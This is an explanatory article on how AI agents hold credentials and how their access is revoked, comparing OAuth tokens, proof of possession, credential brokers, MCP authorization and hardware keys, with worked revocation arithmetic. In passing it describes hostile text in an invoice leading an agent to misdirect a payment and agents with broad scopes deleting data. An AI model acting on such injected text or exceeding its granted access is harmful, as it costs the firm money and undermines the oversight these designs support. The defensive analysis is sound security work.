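# Custody of AI agents' credentials and the tradeoff between revocability and usability

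## Credentials, custody and revocation explained

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions in other software, such as reading a mailbox, updating a database or placing an order. These systems require a credential, which is data or a key that they accept as proof that the holder may act. Custody means who can use, copy, replace or destroy that credential, and revocation means ending the access it gives. People revoke an agent's access when its task is over, when a credential leaks, or when the agent does something nobody asked for. How long revocation takes, from seconds to weeks, depends a good deal on custody arrangements that someone chose long before, often while mainly trying to get the agent to run.

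Arrangements that make revocation fast tend to make the agent less usable in ordinary work, because it stops more often, waits longer, or depends on one more service being up.

A wholesale firm might use an AI agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads suppliers' emails to the accounts address, files each invoice in an online accounting system, and prepares payments at the firm's bank. All three outside services have to recognise the agent. A mistake could leak an email, corrupt the ledger or lose the firm money, and some of these are more serious than others. The finance manager set the agent up and will one day need to stop it.

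### One request, step by step

The simplest way to let the agent in is to give it the finance manager's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with giving a password to any outside program. The program has to store the password, it can do everything the person can do, and the person cannot revoke its access without also revoking access for every other program that uses the same password. The practice continues, and *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people handing their own credentials to agents as a common pattern.

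OAuth, the protocol that Hardt's document defines, replaces the password with a separate, narrower credential. It has four roles. The finance manager is the resource owner, and the agent's software is the client. The accounting company runs both the authorization server, or issuer, which grants tokens and can stop granting them, and the resource server, which holds the ledger and checks each token it receives.

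1. The finance manager logs in on the issuer's own page and approves a scope, a named set of actions such as creating invoices and reading the supplier list. The agent's software never sees her password.
2. The issuer returns a grant, which records her approval. The agent's software identifies itself to the issuer and exchanges the grant for an access token, a string that stands for that scope and a limited lifetime.
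3. A supplier's invoice arrives. The agent extracts the amount and due date and sends the resource server an instruction to file them, with the access token attached.
4. The resource server checks the token, and either files the invoice or refuses.

The resource server can do the check in step 4 in two ways, according to *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It can validate a self-contained token on its own, or check with the issuer that the token is still active. An expired or revoked token should produce an "unauthorized" error, and a valid token with too narrow a scope should produce a different error.

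The choice between those two checks affects how quickly the agent can be stopped. If the finance manager withdraws her approval at the issuer, the issuer can stop granting new tokens at once. But a resource server that validates tokens on its own may keep accepting the old one until it expires, unless it is notified through another channel. Hardt places the interaction between issuer and resource server outside the standard, so the speed of revocation depends partly on engineering that OAuth does not specify.

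The word "agent" covers both the language model, which chooses the action, and the ordinary software around it, which sends the request. Only the software needs the token. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model any access to credentials, because hostile text in its input could cause it to disclose them.

### Secrets that copy, and keys that need not

A password is a secret that a person chooses. An API key is a secret that a service generates for a program, often with no expiry date. A bearer token works for anyone who holds a copy. The companion standard to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* defines it as a token whose holder need not prove possession of a cryptographic key (Jones and Hardt, 2012). With all three, the caller sends the secret itself, so anyone who sees it in transit can reuse it.

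An agent's secret can be exposed in many places. NIST's staff find unprotected keys and tokens in configuration files, notes and logs. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token in a web address because servers are very likely to log the whole address, including the token. Every copy of the secret is identical, so the resource server cannot tell from the secret alone whether the agent or a thief is using it.

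Signatures let a client authenticate without revealing its secret. The client holds a private key and a matching public key, and anyone can use the public key to verify a signature that only the private key can make. The client signs a message and the server verifies it, so the private key never crosses the network. Proof of possession adds this check to a token, so the server accepts the token only from a sender who also controls a particular private key.

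*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies one way for an issuer to tie an access token to the client's public key. For each request, the client signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier, and a hash of the token (a fingerprint that changes if the token does). The resource server verifies the signature, confirms that the key is the one tied to the token, and checks that the hash matches the token it received. Someone who finds the token in a log would still need the client's private key to sign requests.

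None of this makes the private key hard to steal, since a key in an ordinary file can be copied as easily as a password. The protection comes from storage that signs with the key but does not release it. For revocation, the most important difference is whether a secret can be copied. If it can, its owner can never be sure how many copies exist and has to cancel it at every system that accepts it. A key that cannot be copied can be used only through the place that stores it, so the owner can stop all use by cutting off that place.

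Requiring the client to sign a statement each time it uses a token prevents most misuse of stolen tokens. However, Fett and colleagues point out that malicious code running inside the client can request signatures just as the client does. It can even request statements dated in the future and steal them along with the token, to use later from somewhere else. As an optional remedy, they propose that the server supply an unpredictable value that each statement must include, so that nobody can prepare statements far ahead.

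A signature also does not show that the firm wanted the action. For example, hidden text in a supplier's invoice could lead the model to prepare a payment to the wrong account, even though no secret has leaked and every signature is genuine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about credentials in general, that possession proofs reduce replay by thieves but do not establish that the agent chose a tool for an authorized purpose. The firm needs narrow permissions and a quick way to withdraw them to protect itself against an agent that has been misled but whose keys are safe.

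### Four custody models

Under delegated OAuth access, the issuer keeps a record of what the finance manager approved, and the agent holds tokens based on that approval. She can withdraw the approval at the issuer without changing her password or affecting other programs.

When an agent holds only short-lived tokens, something else, such as the issuer, has to keep renewing them. To revoke the agent's access, people stop the renewals and wait for the current tokens to expire.

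A hardware key is a private key stored in a device that signs with the key but does not export it. An agent can get signatures only while it can reach the device. People can end the agent's access by disconnecting the device or by setting each system to reject the matching public key.

With threshold signatures, each of several holders has a share of the signing key, and no single party has the complete key. A set number of holders must take part to produce a signature. For example, a scheme might require two of three shares, with one on the agent's server, one with the finance department and one in reserve. The agent can no longer sign once the other holders stop cooperating with it.

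These models are easy to combine. The invoice agent might use delegated access for the mailbox, with short-lived tokens tied to a hardware key, while each payment needs a threshold signature. A firm can also put a credential broker in front of any of these models. The broker is a service that keeps the lasting credential and either gives the agent short-lived tokens or makes calls on its behalf. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a broker that makes the calls, in which a custodian checks that the user approved a specific operation and then performs it. Because the broker holds the secret and the agent never does, the firm has to guard the broker accordingly.

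### What counts as revocable, and what counts as usable

Revocability has three measures, and a system can do well on one of them while failing another.

Revocation delay is the time from the decision to revoke a credential until the last system stops accepting it. If the mail service stops accepting the invoice agent's credential after a minute, the accounting system after an hour and the bank the next morning, the delay lasts until the next morning. The delay does not include the time a thief can use the credential before anyone notices, which may be far longer.

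Revocation reach is how much of an agent's authority actually ends when its credential is revoked, including credentials derived from the original and work already in a queue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which an agent has left a message in a remote queue and a reservation with a provider. Its controller receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the starting token, and sees the local process exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. Similarly, if an agent submits a payment on Tuesday for execution on Thursday and the finance manager revokes its token on Wednesday, the money still leaves on Thursday unless the bank rechecks the agent's authority or the manager cancels the payment separately.

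Revocation is precise if other agents and users can keep working afterward. Changing a shared password is very imprecise because it locks out everyone who uses it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends in *Secure access keys* that each application have a different key, so that the owner can revoke one without disabling the others. Many organizations evidently don't do this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an earlier source's figures that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

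Revocation is harder to make both thorough and precise when agents share services. Suppose the invoice agent and a purchasing agent both send documents to one text-extraction service. Shutting that service down would stop everything the invoice agent had started there, but it would also stop the purchasing agent's legitimate work. Leaving it running could let it finish jobs on authority that the firm has withdrawn. Zhu and Wang propose letting the shared service continue only after it has switched, explicitly and on the record, to an approval that does not depend on the revoked one.

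Two of the four measures of usability are interruptions and added waiting time. An interruption occurs when the agent stops until a person logs in, approves something or touches a device. Interruptions take time, and NIST's staff warn that a stream of requests also leads people to click "allow" by reflex, a form of approval fatigue. Added waiting time is the delay that checks and signatures add to each call. A tenth of a second is negligible for one invoice but adds up to 15 minutes over nine thousand consecutive calls.

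Another measure is the work lost when a service is down. If the issuer is down when the agent's token expires, invoices pile up even though the mailbox, the ledger and the bank are all working. The last measure is how hard it is to recover from losing a key, which varies widely. AWS lets a customer download a secret access key only when creating it, so a customer who loses one has to create another, which is a minor nuisance. Losing the only device that can sign for the firm's bank account could be much more disruptive.

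### The case of the permanent API key

Suppose the accounting system also offers API keys that never expire. A developer creates one and pastes it into the agent's configuration file, and the agent runs for two years without a login prompt. Few credentials would do better on the usability measures, because the key needs no renewals and an outage at a token issuer therefore cannot stop the agent.

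Meanwhile, the configuration file containing the key has been backed up, the key has been logged during a failed request, and a contractor has kept a copy on a laptop. AWS warns that anyone with a customer's access keys has the same level of access as the customer, and that long-term keys stay valid until someone revokes them by hand. Each copy therefore works until someone finds out about it and revokes the key.

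Deleting the key at the service can disable every copy at once, so the revocation delay might be only minutes. The work around the deletion is harder. Somebody first has to notice the leak and work out which key it was. If three other programs rely on the same key, the finance manager must either break them or track them down and issue replacements while the leaked copy goes on working. Surapani and colleagues rate the revocability of static API keys as "manual, irregular", which is about right.

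At the other extreme, a firm could require the finance manager to approve every call the agent makes. She could then stop any new call immediately by withholding approval. But at three calls per invoice and a hundred invoices a day, she would have to review three hundred requests a day, and the agent would sit idle whenever she was away.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The evidence for where a firm should settle between those extremes varies widely in kind and strength. Surapani and colleagues label the works in their review by type of evidence so that readers do not mistake a conceptual preprint for a tested system, and the same distinction is useful here.

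Protocol analysis, the close reading of standards such as Hardt's, shows what a conforming system must do and what the standard leaves open, but not how a particular bank built its servers. Formal models can prove that a property holds in every case they cover, and a single valid counterexample, like Zhu and Wang's queued message, is enough to refute the idea that revoking a token always stops the work. Zhu and Wang's proofs rest on stated assumptions, including that the system accounts for every route by which the agent's authority can travel. Their software tests matched the expected outcome in all 17 cases but ran without any real outside provider. Such tests show that a mechanism works as specified, but provide little evidence of how often real services meet the conditions it depends on.

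Field data, such as counts of leaked keys that still work, come from real systems and can show how widespread a problem is. But they cover only the leaks researchers could find, and they seldom show why a key stayed active. Experiments on people can isolate a cause, for example by testing whether more frequent prompts make them approve requests more carelessly, but participants with nothing at stake may behave differently from a finance manager with a payment run due. Incident reports describe how failures unfold under pressure, and one good report proves that a failure is possible. They are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because most incidents go unpublished and the affected company often writes the account.

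Expert guidance draws on experience that no experiment has captured. NIST's post is based on public comments and long discussions with the people building these systems. An IETF working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, a sign that engineers find the approach sensible. Only measurement can show whether firms that follow such advice revoke agents faster.

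## Delegated OAuth access and short-lived tokens

After the finance manager approves the invoice agent once, it may work for months without asking her to log in again. OAuth makes this possible by giving the agent's software two tokens. The software attaches a short-lived access token to every request. It sends the refresh token only to the issuer, which returns a new access token each time. The refresh token lasts much longer, so whoever holds it strongly influences how quickly the firm can end the agent's access.

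### From consent to renewal

The finance manager gives this approval in a web browser, and Kasselman and colleagues advise logging in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey. The grant comes back as a short code. The agent's software authenticates itself to the issuer and exchanges the code for an access token and usually a refresh token. Kasselman and colleagues rule out a static client secret for this step because it would be another permanent key that could leak.

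Many access tokens are signed records that the resource server can read. The record identifies the agent, the person it acts for, the service that should accept the token (its audience), the scope and the expiry time. Because the agent and the person have separate entries, a firm can cut off the agent without disabling the person's login, and its logs show which of them acted. Firms that let agents use a person's login lose both advantages. *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), by an OpenID Foundation working group, describes private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to email and document stores as the firm's partners. The logs then record the assistants' actions as the partners'.

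When the access token expires, the software sends the refresh token to the issuer, which checks that the approval still stands and returns a new access token without the finance manager noticing. The issuer can also refuse, which makes renewal an easy point at which to cut off access. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft guide for US agencies and their cloud providers, explains that refresh tokens let a provider stop issuing access tokens without the overhead of making every one revocable.

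Some agents, such as one that reconciles the ledger every night, act for no particular person. Such an agent presents its own credential to the issuer and receives an access token, with no consent page. It doesn't need a refresh token because it can present the credential again whenever it needs a new access token. A thief who copies the credential can also obtain new tokens.

### Why scopes are broader than the task

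The accounting company chose its OAuth scopes before the invoice agent existed. One might let a program create, change and delete invoices for every supplier. The finance manager wants the agent to file only this month's invoices from suppliers she already knows, but no scope matches that. The company could define thousands of narrower scopes, but few people would read the resulting consent page.

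Agents make the mismatch worse because nobody knows at the time of consent exactly which actions the task will need. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may discover a resource or choose a different tool only after seeing intermediate results. If a developer asks for narrow scopes, the agent keeps stopping to request more. Broad scopes avoid these interruptions, but NIST warns in its post on agents that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data while pursuing its goal, and could delete an entire dataset.

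An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the fixed label with a structured description, such as permission to pay one named supplier up to €2,000 before Friday. The bank's software has to support those fields, and somebody has to fill them in. Kasselman and colleagues treat how to translate a plain-language task into specific access requests as out of scope.

Researchers have tried to automate the choice of scopes. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that gives a token the scopes whose meaning best matches the task, and another, MiniScope, that selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan. Matching by meaning may depend on a language model's judgement, so a loosely worded task could still produce a token that is too broad. MiniScope depends on the quality of the plan. If the plan needlessly includes deleting records, MiniScope would select permission to delete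 them.

OAuth assumes that one owner grants access to one client, which makes shared agents difficult to handle. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an agent serving a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions, and notes that current frameworks have no way to work out whose permissions apply.

Coarse scopes also make revocation less precise. If the invoice agent starts filing duplicates, the finance manager would want to block its writes to the ledger but let it keep answering questions about old invoices. If one scope covers both reading and writing, she has to revoke both and approve the agent again later. A manager who expects this disruption may put off revoking access.

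### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent hands part of its work to a second agent, which checks bank details against the supplier list. The easiest method is for the invoice agent to pass on its own access token. The second agent could then do everything the first can, and the accounting system would record both under one name. Kasselman and colleagues call a tool's forwarding of access tokens it receives an anti-pattern, because it increases the risk of theft and of attacks that spread from one service to the next.

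Token exchange, which the IETF standardized as RFC 8693, avoids the handover. A program sends the issuer its existing token, specifies the service and scope it needs, and can add a second token that identifies the agent now acting. The issuer checks the request against its rules and returns a new token. In this case, the new token would allow the second agent only to read the supplier list.

Scopes should only narrow along such a chain, because no agent can legitimately pass on more than the finance manager approved. Surapani and colleagues call well-formed delegation "monotonically attenuating", meaning that authority never grows from one step to the next. If it could grow, an agent with few rights could get more by asking an agent with broader rights to act for it, a weakness that security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Rights can also accumulate across agents. The OpenID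 Foundation notes that if one agent has access to email and another to financial systems, an agent able to impersonate both has access to everything.

An issuer can enforce the narrowing of permissions if every token exchange passes through it. Alternatively, the rule can be built into the token itself. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system built on Macaroons, which are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. An agent can then prepare a more restricted token for a helper without contacting the issuer.

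Narrowing limits what the second agent can do, but does not ensure that its access ends when the first agent's does. RFC 8693 treats each exchange as a one-time event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and it leaves each implementation to decide whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one. The firm might therefore revoke the invoice agent's token while the helper's token still works.

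Exchanging tokens can also extend access past the original token's expiry. If an agent exchanges a 60-minute token in its last minute for a new one that lasts a full hour, and two more agents in turn do the same, the final token outlives the original by almost three hours. An issuer can prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one it came from.

The same problem arises inside a single service, where one request may pass through many small programs. An attacker who finds the access token in a log file or crash dump could use it to start a new, larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the service swap the access token for a transaction token when the request enters. The transaction token records details such as the amount and works only for that transaction. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation reported that few systems had implemented the transaction token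 specification.

### How access ends

Only expiry ends access without requiring a message to anyone. A resource server with a working clock rejects an expired token even if the issuer has lost track of it. NIST's draft generally recommends that access tokens last no more than one hour, with shorter lifetimes for riskier resources, and that cloud providers let customers choose the lifetime.

The OpenID Foundation wants tokens to last only minutes for most agent operations, but its members have seen production systems that keep tokens lasting four months in a vault for agents to use. If a firm revoked such a token at a random point in its lifetime and the service checked only the expiry date, the token would keep working for another two months on average.

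AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, guidance for computing services that researchers share, notes that users, operators and security experts disagree about how long tokens should last. Each group faces different drawbacks, so more technical analysis is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

Revoking a token under the standard RFC 7009 means sending it to the issuer. Cancelling a refresh token stops all later renewals. Cancelling an access token helps only at resource servers that the cancellation has reached, and Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) note in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that, according to the standard itself, it may reach some servers later than others. One login can produce many access tokens across many services. NIST's draft describes cutting off all of them as "extremely complicated if not technically impossible" when each service validates tokens by itself.

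A draft standard, Global Token Revocation, would at least reduce the number of requests by letting one system ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens. Liu and colleagues explain that the draft distinguishes accepting the request from completing it, and makes notice of completion optional. Completion refers only to the issuer's own records and does not require confirmation from the servers that accept the tokens.

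Under RFC 7662, a resource server can check a token's status with the issuer before acting on a request. If it does this on every call, access ends almost as soon as the issuer updates its record. However, the checks add traffic and make the resource server dependent on the issuer. A thousand agents each making ten calls a minute would generate 10,000 checks a minute. The resource server can reduce this load by reusing each answer for a minute, but a revoked token may then work for up to a minute longer.

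If the issuer goes down, the resource server must either refuse every call or accept tokens it cannot check. NIST's draft describes centrally checked sessions as more secure because people can revoke them, but says they have historically seemed less practical for large decentralized systems and usually do not work across organizations. The last limit matters for the invoice agent, because its mailbox, ledger and bank belong to three different companies.

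With pushed events, the issuer notifies other services when it ends a session or disables an account, without waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines a common way to send these notices. Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, a service that receives one must enforce it without undue delay and stop relying on saved tokens and decisions that are no longer valid.

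Microsoft's continuous access evaluation applies a similar idea to its own cloud services. *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* reports a single test in which a disabled account could still query Microsoft's systems for about nine seconds. One trial shows that a delay of this length is possible but can't establish a typical figure.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a revocation notice arrives but is not passed on. They placed eight gateways between test calls and two real services, a file store and a database. Each gateway stored a copy of the agent's permission. An identity server sent revocation notices to two receivers, each of which forwarded them to four gateways. The researchers then blocked only the connections between one receiver and its gateways.

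That receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, so the identity server could reasonably record a successful delivery. The receiver's four gateways still let through all 112 test calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and each call changed a file or a database row. This happened in all 30 repetitions and again on a separate set of machines. When the notice was delivered normally, every call was blocked. The figure of 112 reflects how the test calls were divided up and does not measure how often such faults occur in practice.

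Another version of the test used a live agent that could react to refusals. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. When the connection was blocked, it made 344 further calls, which led to 145 changes. Letting receivers fetch notices themselves also worked, but they could not recover a notice they had already acknowledged, because the sender no longer held it for delivery. A firm that wants to know whether an agent has stopped therefore needs confirmation from the gateways and the affected services. Short token lifetimes are still a useful backstop because they limit how long an agent can keep its access after a missed notice.

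### How long deleted cloud keys keep working

Even a single company's servers can take a while to stop accepting a revoked credential. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured the delay by creating a key, deleting it, and sending three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Over ten trials, the last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16.

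Access faded unevenly after deletion. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. In a further experiment with machines in three regions, a median of about 49% of requests from the United States and Europe succeeded during the delay, compared with 22% from Southeast Asia. The deletion page displayed a message that the key could no longer make requests, and users had no way to speed up revocation or see when it had finished.

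Leon found that a newer type of key for Google's Gemini models stopped working about one minute after deletion, and that keys for service accounts, which belong to programs, stopped after about five seconds. Google's size therefore does not explain a 23-minute delay. Leon also cites another researcher's finding that deleted keys for Amazon's cloud worked for four more seconds, which was long enough for someone holding one to create new credentials with it.

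Ten external trials at a modest request rate cannot establish the longest possible delay, and Leon advises allowing 30 minutes. Google first closed the report without planning a fix, then reopened it on May 22, 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delays may have shortened since the trials. The trials still show that a permanent key may keep working after its owner deletes it for longer than the full life of a five-minute token.

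### The arithmetic of token lifetimes

If a firm has 1,000 agents whose tokens each last *L* minutes, and the agents renew at expiry with renewals evenly spread over time, the issuer handles 1,000/*L* renewals a minute. If resource servers don't check token status, an agent revoked at a random moment can keep using its current token until it expires. That token has between zero and *L* minutes left, or *L*/2 minutes on average.

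Five-minute tokens need 200 renewals a minute and remain valid for an average of 2.5 minutes after revocation. Sixty-minute tokens need about 17 renewals a minute and remain valid for an average of 30 minutes after revocation.

The order reverses when the issuer fails. Agents can't renew their tokens during an outage, so they stop one by one as the tokens expire. In a 30-minute outage, all the agents with five-minute tokens stop within five minutes, while about half of those with sixty-minute tokens stop before the outage ends. The agents' total idle time is 27,500 agent-minutes with five-minute tokens and 7,500 with sixty-minute tokens.

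If agents renew their sixty-minute tokens when half the lifetime remains, every agent has at least 30 minutes left when the outage begins, so it stops none of them. However, the issuer handles twice as many renewals, and a token keeps working for an average of 45 minutes after revocation instead of 30.

| Arrangement | Renewals per minute | Average validity after revocation | Agents stopped by the end of a 30-minute outage | Agent-minutes lost |
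|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-minute tokens, renewed at expiry | 200 | 2.5 minutes | 1,000 | 27,500 |
| 60-minute tokens, renewed at expiry | about 17 | 30 minutes | about 500 | 7,500 |
| 60-minute tokens, renewed at half-life | about 33 | 45 minutes | 0 | 0 |

With renewal at expiry, shortening token lifetimes from sixty minutes to five ends each revoked agent's access 27.5 minutes sooner on average, but loses another 20,000 agent-minutes in each such outage. That isn't worthwhile for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it may be for one that can move money, because half an hour is long enough to make many payments, some of which will be hard to recover. The renewals themselves add little load, at 200 a minute, or between three and four a second.

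A firm can set different token lifetimes for different scopes, such as five minutes for preparing payments and an hour for reading the mailbox. It can also keep lifetimes short and run a second issuer in another location, so that an outage at one issuer is less likely to stop agents from renewing their tokens.

### The refresh token and the credential broker

The calculation assumes that revocation stops renewals. Until someone revokes the refresh token, a thief who has copied it can keep getting new access tokens for as long as the issuer accepts it. A five-minute access token then gives little protection, because the thief can replace it each time it expires.

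OAuth partly protects against stolen refresh tokens by requiring the issuer to check that a refresh token comes from the client that received it. A client with its own secret has to present that as well. But an agent that stores its refresh token in a file often keeps its client secret in the same place, and someone who can read one can probably read both. NIST's draft recommends extra controls for refresh tokens that programs use without a person present, including device registration and monitoring for signs of compromise. High-assurance services may do without refresh tokens and require a new login, so an agent would need a person available to log in.

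Forgotten refresh tokens are a problem even when nobody steals them. The OpenID Foundation warns that an agent may still have active refresh tokens after finishing its task. The access tokens from that task will all have expired, so someone who checks the system quickly might conclude that the agent has no access left.

A credential broker keeps the refresh token away from the agent. The agent authenticates to the broker and asks for access to the ledger. The broker checks the firm's rules, uses the refresh token to get an access token that lasts a few minutes, and gives the access token to the agent. Someone who steals everything the agent holds can use the access token until it expires, and can also use whatever access they obtain by impersonating the agent to the broker. To revoke the agent's access, the firm removes it from the broker's list and waits for the last access token to expire.

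If the broker makes the calls itself, the firm can stop the agent's next call without waiting for a token to expire. MiniScope works this way, according to Zhou and Zhang, forwarding an agent's requests during a session without ever showing the agent a reusable credential. The protection depends on every request going through the broker. An old API key left in the agent's settings would let the agent bypass it.

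Brokers also help with services that accept only permanent keys. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation complained that direct access to most language models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required API keys, and that some organizations ran gateways solely to keep those keys away from agents.

Critics reply that a broker becomes a single target and a single point of failure. An attacker who takes it over gets every agent's lasting credentials. The 2025 breach of Salesloft's Drift chat product shows the danger of one company holding access for many others: attackers used stolen tokens to reach the data of many Drift customers. A broker outage also stops every agent, even if the services they use are running. If the issuer and the broker are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, agents can get new tokens about 99.8% of the time, and expected downtime in a 30-day month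 rises from 43 minutes with the issuer alone to 86 minutes.

The objection is sound, but OAuth already concentrates risk at the issuer. As NIST's draft explains, someone who steals an issuer's signing key can forge tokens, and revoking an individual agent doesn't stop them. NIST therefore wants issuers to replace these keys at least every 30 days where many customers share one, and at least every three months where each customer has its own. Large systems also keep the key in dedicated hardware. A firm can protect its broker with the same care, and can run separate brokers for payments and email so that neither holds all the credentials.

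Whether a broker is worthwhile depends mostly on how many agents the firm has. If forty agents have their refresh tokens in separate configuration files, a broker gives the firm one place to check and revoke their access, which probably outweighs the added risk. A firm with a single agent that reads a calendar gains much less and has one more service to keep running.

### Proof of possession and workload identity

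An agent still needs a credential to authenticate to the broker or the issuer. If that credential is another copied secret, the same custody problem remains. Workload identity solves this by having the computing platform verify a running program's identity, so no developer has to paste in a secret. SPIFFE, a widely used framework for workload identity, assigns each program a unique name. A component of the platform checks facts such as where the program is running and which software it was built from. If these match the firm's rules, the component issues a short-lived certificate and a fresh private key, then replaces both before they expire.

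The firm can refuse to issue a new credential each time the agent needs a renewal. Kasselman and colleagues describe checks at this point on the state of the agent and its environment, which can affect whether it gets a credential and how long the credential lasts. They present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Without explicit revocation, however, a credential works until it expires, and an access token may remain valid after the certificate the agent used to get it has expired.

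The private key can also support proof of possession. With DPoP, which Fett and colleagues specified, the client signs a statement for each request. Mutual TLS instead checks that the client holds the key when the connection opens. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server has to prove its identity. Mutual TLS requires the client to present a certificate too, and an issuer can tie an access token to that certificate. The server then refuses a stolen token if the connection wasn't authenticated with the same certificate.

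Mutual TLS is difficult to use when a proxy or load balancer sits between the agent and the service. Many companies route traffic through these intermediaries, which end one encrypted connection and start another, so the service never sees the agent's certificate. Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing the requests themselves in these cases, because the signature stays with the request across connections. But a signed request isn't tied to a connection, so someone who captures one might send it again. Services limit this risk by accepting each request only once, within a short time, and only at its intended destination.

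Mutual TLS has the same limits as DPoP. Both protect a leaked token, but neither stops an attacker who controls the agent's machine or an agent misled by hostile text.

NIST's draft allows organizations to consider features such as proof of possession when they set token lifetimes. This makes sense for theft, since a stolen token is of little use without the key. But a firm may also need to stop its own misbehaving agent, which has the key. If the firm extends token lifetimes from five minutes to an hour because it has adopted proof of possession, it has to wait up to an hour for that agent's token to expire, unless it has another way to cut the agent off. Agents are more likely than ordinary programs to do something unexpected with valid access, so proof of possession is a weaker reason to give them long-lived tokens.

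### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server lists the tools it offers and an agent calls them. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The protocol's authorization rules therefore affect how a large number of agents obtain and lose access.

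The rules build on OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth that gathers later security advice into one document. The MCP server is the resource server, and the agent's software is the client. Zhou and Zhang describe the result as standard authentication of the two endpoints with coarse-grained scopes, in contrast to research systems that tie authority to specific operations. An MCP server for the ledger might therefore check that the invoice agent may use its tools, without checking that the finance manager wanted this invoice filed.

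As of March 2026, the MCP extensions for DPoP and workload identity were still in draft, and the OpenID Foundation urged the protocol's developers to prioritize them. An MCP connection without such an extension relies on bearer tokens.

MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information mid-task, a feature called elicitation. A dishonest server could use it to ask for a password. NIST's post notes that the protocol specifically warns against requesting sensitive information this way. A click on "allow" in the agent's own window should not count as permission either. Kasselman and colleagues require the agent to turn such a click into a grant from the issuer before it accesses anything protected, so that the firm has a recorded grant it can later withdraw.

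Access to the systems behind the MCP server is harder to revoke. To file an invoice, the server usually has to call the accounting system, which requires a separate credential. The server can get one through token exchange, as Kasselman and colleagues recommend, or it can hold a permanent API key, which makes it a credential broker even if nobody planned it. If the finance manager revokes the agent's token for the MCP server, the server's key for the accounting system still works. This is convenient when other agents use the same server. But if the server is the problem, she has to find the key and revoke it at the accounting system, and the consent page she approved may not have mentioned the key.

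## Hardware keys

Anyone who can read an MCP server's settings can copy an API key stored there. A hardware key prevents this because the device signs with its private key and never releases it. The invoice agent's server could contain a chip that signs whenever the agent's software requests a signature, so the agent could run without the finance manager. Alternatively, she could carry a small device, such as a YubiKey, that signs only when she touches it. She could then block the next signature by not touching the device, but the agent would have to wait for her every time it needed one.

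### Keys that software can call at will

Many business computers contain a trusted platform module, a security chip that creates and stores keys. A secure enclave is a protected area inside a processor. A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated machine that holds keys for many programs, often in a data centre. All three take data from software and return a signature.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the agent's server on Monday and the firm takes the server offline on Tuesday. If the private key was in an ordinary file, the attacker probably has a copy and can keep signing from another machine. If the key was in a chip, the attacker can't make new signatures after Tuesday.

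While an attacker has access to the chip, they can get it to sign anything. At ten signatures a second, ten minutes of access yields 6,000 signatures. Some might create new credentials or schedule payments that outlast the attacker's access. Even after that access ends, the firm has to find out what the key signed, which requires logs that the attacker couldn't alter.

A chip also does not stop an agent from making a wrong payment after misreading an invoice. To prevent that, the firm needs a check between the agent and the key that can refuse requests, such as a person or a broker that caps payments.

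### From challenge to signature

The security keys that people carry rely on two linked standards. *Web Authentication*, from the web standards consortium W3C, defines how a website asks a browser for a signature. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, publishes the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP), which defines how the browser passes that request to the key.

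The finance manager first registers her device with the bank. The device creates a pair of keys for use only with that bank, keeps the private key, and sends the public key to the bank.

1. The bank sends the browser a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
2. The browser records the challenge and the web address of the site that sent it, and computes a hash of that record.
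3. The device receives the hash and the bank's domain name, finds the key for that domain, and waits for a touch. The bank can also require a PIN or fingerprint.
4. The device signs the hash together with some data of its own, including markers that show whether someone touched it and whether it checked a PIN or fingerprint.
5. The bank verifies the signature with the public key. It also checks the challenge, the web address and the markers.

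A thief who records the signature can't use it later, because the next login has a different challenge. A fake banking site fails too, because the device has no key for the fake site's domain. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Specifications* page, every passkey (the alliance's name for such a key pair) is unique and tied to one service's domain.

A hardware key protects the login, but the bank then usually issues a session or a token, and whoever holds it can act without the device. According to a press article that the FIDO Alliance reposted, an agent with a logged-in user's permissions can take hundreds of consequential actions with no further cryptographic proof of what the user wanted.

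### Signing one payment at a time

A bank could instead require a new signature for each payment. One way is to reuse the login procedure with a challenge that depends on the payment. Thales, a French security company, offers an extension that derives the challenge from the transaction details and a random value, so each signature is unique and covers only that payment.

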